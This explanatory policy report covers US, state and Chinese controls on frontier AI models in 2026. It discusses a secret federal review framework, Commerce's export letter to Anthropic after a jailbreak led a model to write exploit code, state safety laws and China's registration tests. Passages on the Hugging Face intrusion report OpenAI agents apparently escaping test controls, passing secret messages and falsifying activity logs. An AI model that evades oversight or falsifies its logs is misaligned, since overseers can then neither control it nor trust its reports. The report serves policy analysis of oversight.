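The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary part could fail if large developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers.

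### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official acknowledged that the document was not classified.

The non-profit group Protect Democracy (2026) requested the framework's text on 7 August and sued four federal bodies for it on 1 September. Its complaint alleges that the administration has shared the terms with a select set of AI companies. The government responded with 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still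 unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which often tests American models before release.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the framework applies to models whose developers do not release their code. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework to companies. The title suggests that this secrecy favors incumbents, since companies that know the rules can prepare for them while newcomers have to guess.

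### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American equivalent of an AI security institute. Under earlier agreements, the institute receives major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require the results to be public. CAISI can test a model and report its findings, but it cannot block a release.

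The executive order gives CAISI a supporting role. The lead agencies must consult its parent institute, among other bodies, and the NSA decides which models count as covered. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing after it had released more than 40 evaluations. The Standing is an obscure outlet, so this report warrants some caution, though it is consistent with the framework's secrecy.

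### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

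Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

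On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details, according to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It was an is-informed letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a given export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

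The order applied only to foreigners, so Americans could legally have kept using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, withdrawing a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

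Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners using Mythos and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for users the government had approved. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in the letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

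During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards too, the shutdown is harder to justify.

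The administration and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight reproduced the exploit from Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The government has not published the evaluation it says it relied on.

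### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limited launch after seeing the company's plans and the models' abilities, and that OpenAI had told the government who the customers were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

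Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. No is-informed letter to OpenAI is publicly known, but the company received its request while its main competitor's best public model was still offline. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward. S&P Global reports that he pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer stays outside the order's process. His answer is probably the best evidence for the critics' claim that the framework is voluntary in name only.

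This kind of control applies when a model is released. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion in July. A list of approved customers could not have prevented the intrusion, because it began in OpenAI's own tests. An is-informed letter can affect internal use, since the one to Anthropic also barred the company's foreign staff. But that restriction is based on nationality, which has little to do with whether a test environment is secure.

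### Did Commerce have the authority?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

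Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern a factual basis. But the letter applied to every foreign national, so it shut out a Canadian paralegal as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce often sends is-informed letters about chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

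Lawyers also dispute whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. An engineer who works directly with a model's weights has probably received the technology, but a customer who types a request and receives an answer has not, because the customer never sees the weights, the design or the code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release of technology. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that using software over the internet is not an export, and all three were still on its website when Commerce sent the letter.

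Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay counters with the example of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different approach, which treats a single answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That would fit a case where a model provides a weapon design, but it would not justify requiring a licence for the whole model. The letter also did not name any controlled item that Fable's answers would help to make.

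The critics have the stronger argument under the current regulations. Reddie attributes the difficulty to a law written for things that cross borders, whereas a hosted model stays on its servers while people abroad use its abilities remotely. Congress could close this gap, and a pending bill would give BIS power over remote access. But the bill also suggests that legislators did not think the bureau already had that power.

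The Trump administration had meanwhile dropped the only rule that named model weights, President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it, but did not formally repeal it until late 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). In November 2026 BIS issued a general rule on remote access to chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not settle whether a chatbot's answer to a foreigner is an export.

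The lack of interagency review is a further weakness. Kessler told Congress that there had been none and that the law did not require any, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, not is-informed letters. Representative Liccardo and his co-signers, four members of Congress with two from each party, had already raised a problem with this position in their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). On their reading, section 4817(b)(2) requires Commerce to complete an interagency and public-notice process before it controls something as an emerging technology. Section 744.22 avoids that process but requires a link to foreign military intelligence. Section 4817 would suit a concern about the technology itself, but Commerce did not take the steps that the members say it requires.

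A court may never resolve this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the order the company was challenging. Nothing prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter to another developer.

### What the Constitution and administrative law allow

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and a president cannot add to them by executive order. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make courts stricter about this. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. A general power to decide which AI models Americans may use would very likely involve such a question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes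 for themselves instead of deferring to the agency. However, judges tend to give the executive more room in matters of national security.

Export law also has unusually weak procedural protections. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. A company that challenges an is-informed letter therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, not merely that the decision was unreasonable.

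The main constitutional obstacle is the First Amendment. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops expression before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to be submitted in advance only if its censor decided quickly, went to court to enforce a ban and carried the burden of proof. If that standard applied to AI models, the letter to Anthropic would fail it, since it took effect immediately, with no hearing and no end date. A review limited to 30 days would come closer to meeting the standard, but it would still need a way to bring the decision before a judge.

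The standard applies only if releasing a model is a form of speech. The closest precedents are challenges to the licences that the government required in the 1990s for exporting encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that it was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

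Those cases concerned code that people write and other people read. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a hosted model that breaks into computers looks more like a tool than a publication. When the government regulates what a tool does rather than the ideas it conveys, courts apply a less strict test that asks whether the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule against providing exploit code to anonymous users might well pass that test, but a ban on a general-purpose model would be harder to defend because people also use it to write essays and do research.

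The difficulty would remain under another statute. The president has wide emergency powers over foreign transactions, but the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Berman Amendment prevents him from using them to control "informational materials". Legion LegalTech has already argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

Informal pressure can also violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission with no power to ban books sent distributors notices about titles it found objectionable, and the police followed up. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint. OpenAI might have been able to make a similar argument about GPT-5.6, but it had little reason to sue an administration whose goodwill it needed for a wider launch. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model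 says about politics as a condition of release. A developer willing to make such a demand public would have a much stronger case against it than against a cybersecurity review.

### Arbitrary licensing or a necessary fast tool?

Critics say the events of June amount to a licensing system without the safeguards of one, because officials decide which models may be released and who may use them first under unpublished criteria. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of one political party receiving a new model before an election while the other waits. Critics also point to the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI suggests that the administration was not only retaliating against Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution rather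 than a request.

The administration attributes that difference to Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness" and had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously. Several of the outlet's sources said officials had also warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to the company denies that it ever refused to fix anything. The official's explanation supports the critics in one respect, because it makes a company's attitude part of the reason for a control that is supposed to depend on how dangerous the model is.

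The administration's case is strongest on speed. Anyone who learns of a working jailbreak can use it, and writing a rule takes months. The letter got results the same evening, and within three weeks Anthropic had a new classifier and had made commitments that no statute required. The European Commission, which has explicit powers and published procedures, could rely only on conversations until August. Asked whether his bureau should write more rules in advance, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

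Acting quickly also makes mistakes more harmful. The shutdown took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems, and allied countries lost part of their cyber defences, as Axios reported. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the shutdown was a response to something that much weaker models could already do. The company argues that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Commerce has not said what standard it applied, which makes that prediction hard to test.

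The two sides disagree less about whether the government should have the power to restrict models than their language suggests. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Such a law could still let the government act almost as quickly, since a judge can review an emergency order after it takes effect.

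### What export controls cannot do about published weights

The letter worked because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Once a model's weights are public, a letter from Commerce would do little, because the developer no longer controls the copies and most of the people who hold them are unknown. The Export Administration Regulations also exclude published software. The Diffusion Rule tried to control weights but exempted open models, which Reddie says is because they can't be contained once published.

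Commerce could try to order an American developer not to publish a model's weights before release. That would be the clearest case of prior restraint, because posting weights for anyone to download is much more like publishing than running a paid service is. If Protect Democracy describes the voluntary framework correctly, it includes no review of such models, so federal oversight is weakest for the models that nobody can recall after release.

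An American order also has little power over a foreign developer that trains and publishes a model abroad. Chip controls can delay its next model but not one it has already released. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit from Amazon's report, and it stayed available throughout the weeks when Fable was offline.

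## What do US state laws add, and could Congress replace them?

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Their laws work quite differently from the federal controls of June 2026. They require developers to publish their own safety rules and report certain incidents to the state, but none gives officials a general power to stop an unsafe release. Congress could override all three laws, and the leading House bill would partly override them and give a new federal office some powers.

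### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the Act's fines do not apply to it.

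SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

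A large developer's central duty is to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, though it may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

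The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give a public authority some information about models that may never be released to the public, but the information is only as reliable as the company's own assessment.

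Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim like Hugging Face could report an incident without waiting for the developer to do so.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and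 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The same company could face a fine of €15 million under the EU's AI Act.

### New York and Illinois

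New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text follows California's law and drops the ban on unsafe releases.

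Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers, will supervise them. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, this office can make rules. That power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could adapt New York's requirements without new legislation, while California's emergency office has almost no power to add to SB 53.

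The office will share enforcement with New York's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment lowered these maximums from $10 million and $30 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

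In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It borrows most of its duties from the other two laws but adds one that neither has. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

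Developers can't easily build a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws amount to a de facto national standard. Legislators cited by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

Under all three laws, the developer writes its own safety rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. Legislators therefore do not have to guess which tests will make sense for next year's models, and a company cannot easily complain that its own rules are unworkable. The rules can also affect what developers do. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its upcoming model Astra until stronger security controls were in place, after the model reached a critical threshold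 for autonomous cyberattacks.

SB 53's weakness is that it lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A careful developer that makes ambitious promises therefore runs a greater legal risk than a careless one that makes vague promises. Developers must publish changes to their frameworks and give reasons, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. Still, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies, recently warned that many of them were retreating from safety commitments, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED.

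SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave out most of the stronger tools. Neither gives officials the right to test a model, order its withdrawal or block its release because it is dangerous. The EU's AI Office can do the first two, at least on paper. Illinois adds an outside audit, but the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the law, not whether a model is safe enough to release.

California nearly had a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight members of Congress from California urged him to, calling the risks hypothetical. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told the news site Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that claim, and a company could have passed an audit and still misconfigured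 a test environment months later. But an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on those tests.

New York's experience was similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. The frontier laws were therefore fairly easy for the leading companies to accept, and require little that those companies had not already promised.

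### What California has enforced

SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as high risk, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have applied those safeguards.

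OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

If the clarification only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had broken nothing. If it changed the meaning, it may have been a material modification, which SB 53 required OpenAI to publish in the framework itself with a justification. The case depends on how to read an unclear rule that OpenAI itself wrote. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no action on the complaint is publicly known.

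The Hugging Face attack was a harder test, and SB 53 largely failed it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is because three of the four parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm. Two of them cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control, but only if these cause death or injury. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

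The remaining ground for reporting the attack is that a model deceived its developer to get around its controls. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, thinks the attack may have met some of these conditions but finds it much less clear that it met them all. Later evidence somewhat strengthened the case for reporting. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. The condition of increased catastrophic risk is the most open to dispute.

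Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, then asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California eventually acted, mainly through older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and followed it with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At the end of that month, he told an audience that his team was also looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of assuring the public that it strictly controlled experiments while it deliberately removed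 safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

The heading of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because that law treats breaking another law as an unfair practice. Under the older laws, a court could also order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, which SB 53 does not expressly provide for. Nobody is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

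States without a frontier law have also pressured OpenAI. In August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation of the attack, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Bird is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat, so concern about the attack has crossed party lines.

### Attempts to override or supplement state law

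In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at removing state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous, and agencies to look for ways to withhold some grants from states that kept them. It also called for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

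A lasting override has to come from Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main bargain, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), is that states would lose the power to regulate model development for three years and frontier developers would get federal duties instead. The draft was a considerable shift for Obernolte, who had supported a 2025 proposal that would have overridden nearly all state laws specific to AI and put almost nothing in their place.

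Few people liked the bill. The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Three years is a long time in this field, and in that time California could not have tightened its rules on model development in response to an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

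After seven weeks of consultation, the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, says the largest developers would publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill would preempt less state law than the earlier draft, and one supporting group praised its "meaningful emergency response authority". Endorsements collected by a sponsor are bound to be favourable, but several of the endorsers had criticised the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new bill the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced anywhere, but warned that passing it would be a "pretty heavy lift".

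The FRONTIER Act would in effect adopt the states' design, including Illinois's audits, and add a national supervisor. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects federal audits to help the government understand how developers use models internally. That would fill a gap in federal oversight, since Executive Order 14409 relies on companies to volunteer their models before release.

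Two other proposals focus more on stopping models. As its name suggests, the AI Kill Switch Act is about shutting models down, an idea California had considered in SB 1047. A Senate draft would go further by combining a duty of care with a power to block releases. Under a duty of care, a developer must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whatever its own framework requires, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising little in that framework. The power to block releases would bring the United States closest to requiring approval before release, and would most directly raise the First Amendment problems of prior restraint.

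In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed another route to mandatory testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that deployed without complying at least $1 million a day. These fines would be a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's because they grow for as long as the violation continues.

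### One national rule or several state ones?

Only three states have laws on frontier models, and those laws are deliberately similar. The first companies affected are also large enough to employ lawyers in every state. This weakens the usual argument for a single federal law, which is that companies should not have to follow 50 different ones. Compliance would cost more if other states passed laws with different definitions and deadlines.

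A better argument is that the federal government has abilities no state can match. It holds classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, employs specialists who can test models against that information, and can deal with other governments. If an emergency office in Sacramento receives a report that a model has designed a dangerous pathogen, it can do little except pass the report on. State laws also raise a question of democratic fairness, since people in Texas have no vote on rules that Californians effectively make for them. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and does not regret it, told Mission Local that regulation belongs at the federal level, with a new institute to regulate how developers train their models.

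One argument for state action is that Congress has not acted, so every statutory safety duty specific to frontier developers in the US comes from state law. States have also tried different approaches that Congress can copy, such as Illinois's audits. State enforcement is also useful when the federal government is secretive or unwilling to enforce. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing models, whereas SB 53 and the complaint against OpenAI are public.

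The two positions are closer than they seem. Federal law could set minimum requirements that states may exceed, or it could bar states from going further. California and New York already let developers follow approved federal incident-reporting standards instead of the state's own. The harder question is when federal law should replace state laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that promotes independent audits, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. If Congress preempted state laws as soon as it passed the bill, developers could have fewer duties while the new office hired staff and accredited auditors.

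### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but considers a federal standard and tougher oversight possible. Congress now looks unlikely to override state laws broadly without imposing federal duties, since many Democrats opposed this even when they were in the minority. A strict federal law will not be easy to pass either, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto any bill that passes.

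If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. By then the New York and Illinois laws will have taken effect. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should change which models and developers SB 53 covers. The department does not have to review the law's definition of a critical safety incident, under which the Hugging Face attack was not reportable.

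## How does China control AI models?

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any American law requires this. But officials designed the assessment mainly to block illegal and politically unwelcome content, and it doesn't cover what a developer does with a model in its own laboratory. Chinese rules on dangerous capabilities are newer, and most are still guidance or drafts.

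### Who can order what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct power over AI services. It runs the registration system, inspects providers and can order them to correct or suspend a service. It took on this role fairly late. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the CAC was still marginal when the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 national AI plan.

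The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecoms and internet businesses, so it controls permits that AI companies need. It was also one of the seven bodies that issued the 2023 rules on generative AI.

The Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry jointly decide which technologies may be exported. Their catalogue, available in English as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, bans some exports and requires a licence for others. An office in the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, reviews foreign investments for security risks and can prohibit a takeover.

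### How a chatbot gets registered

China's system grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023). Both require a company to file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*). Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires providers of generative services with the same potential influence to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

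The company first tests its own training data and model. It follows a method set out in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published in February 2024. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic hatred to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

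Two further sets of questions test refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history and political institutions, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that declines to discuss anything sensitive.

The company then applies through the CAC's local office. ChinaTalk found that filing an algorithm is largely a formality, but registering a large model involves several rounds in which officials test the model themselves. The process can still be quick. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect.

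By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national registration in China, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* adds 48 for January and February 2026, and the next notice adds 72 for March and April, for a total of 868. By then, another 530 applications had registered locally, the simpler route for products that run on a model someone else has already registered.

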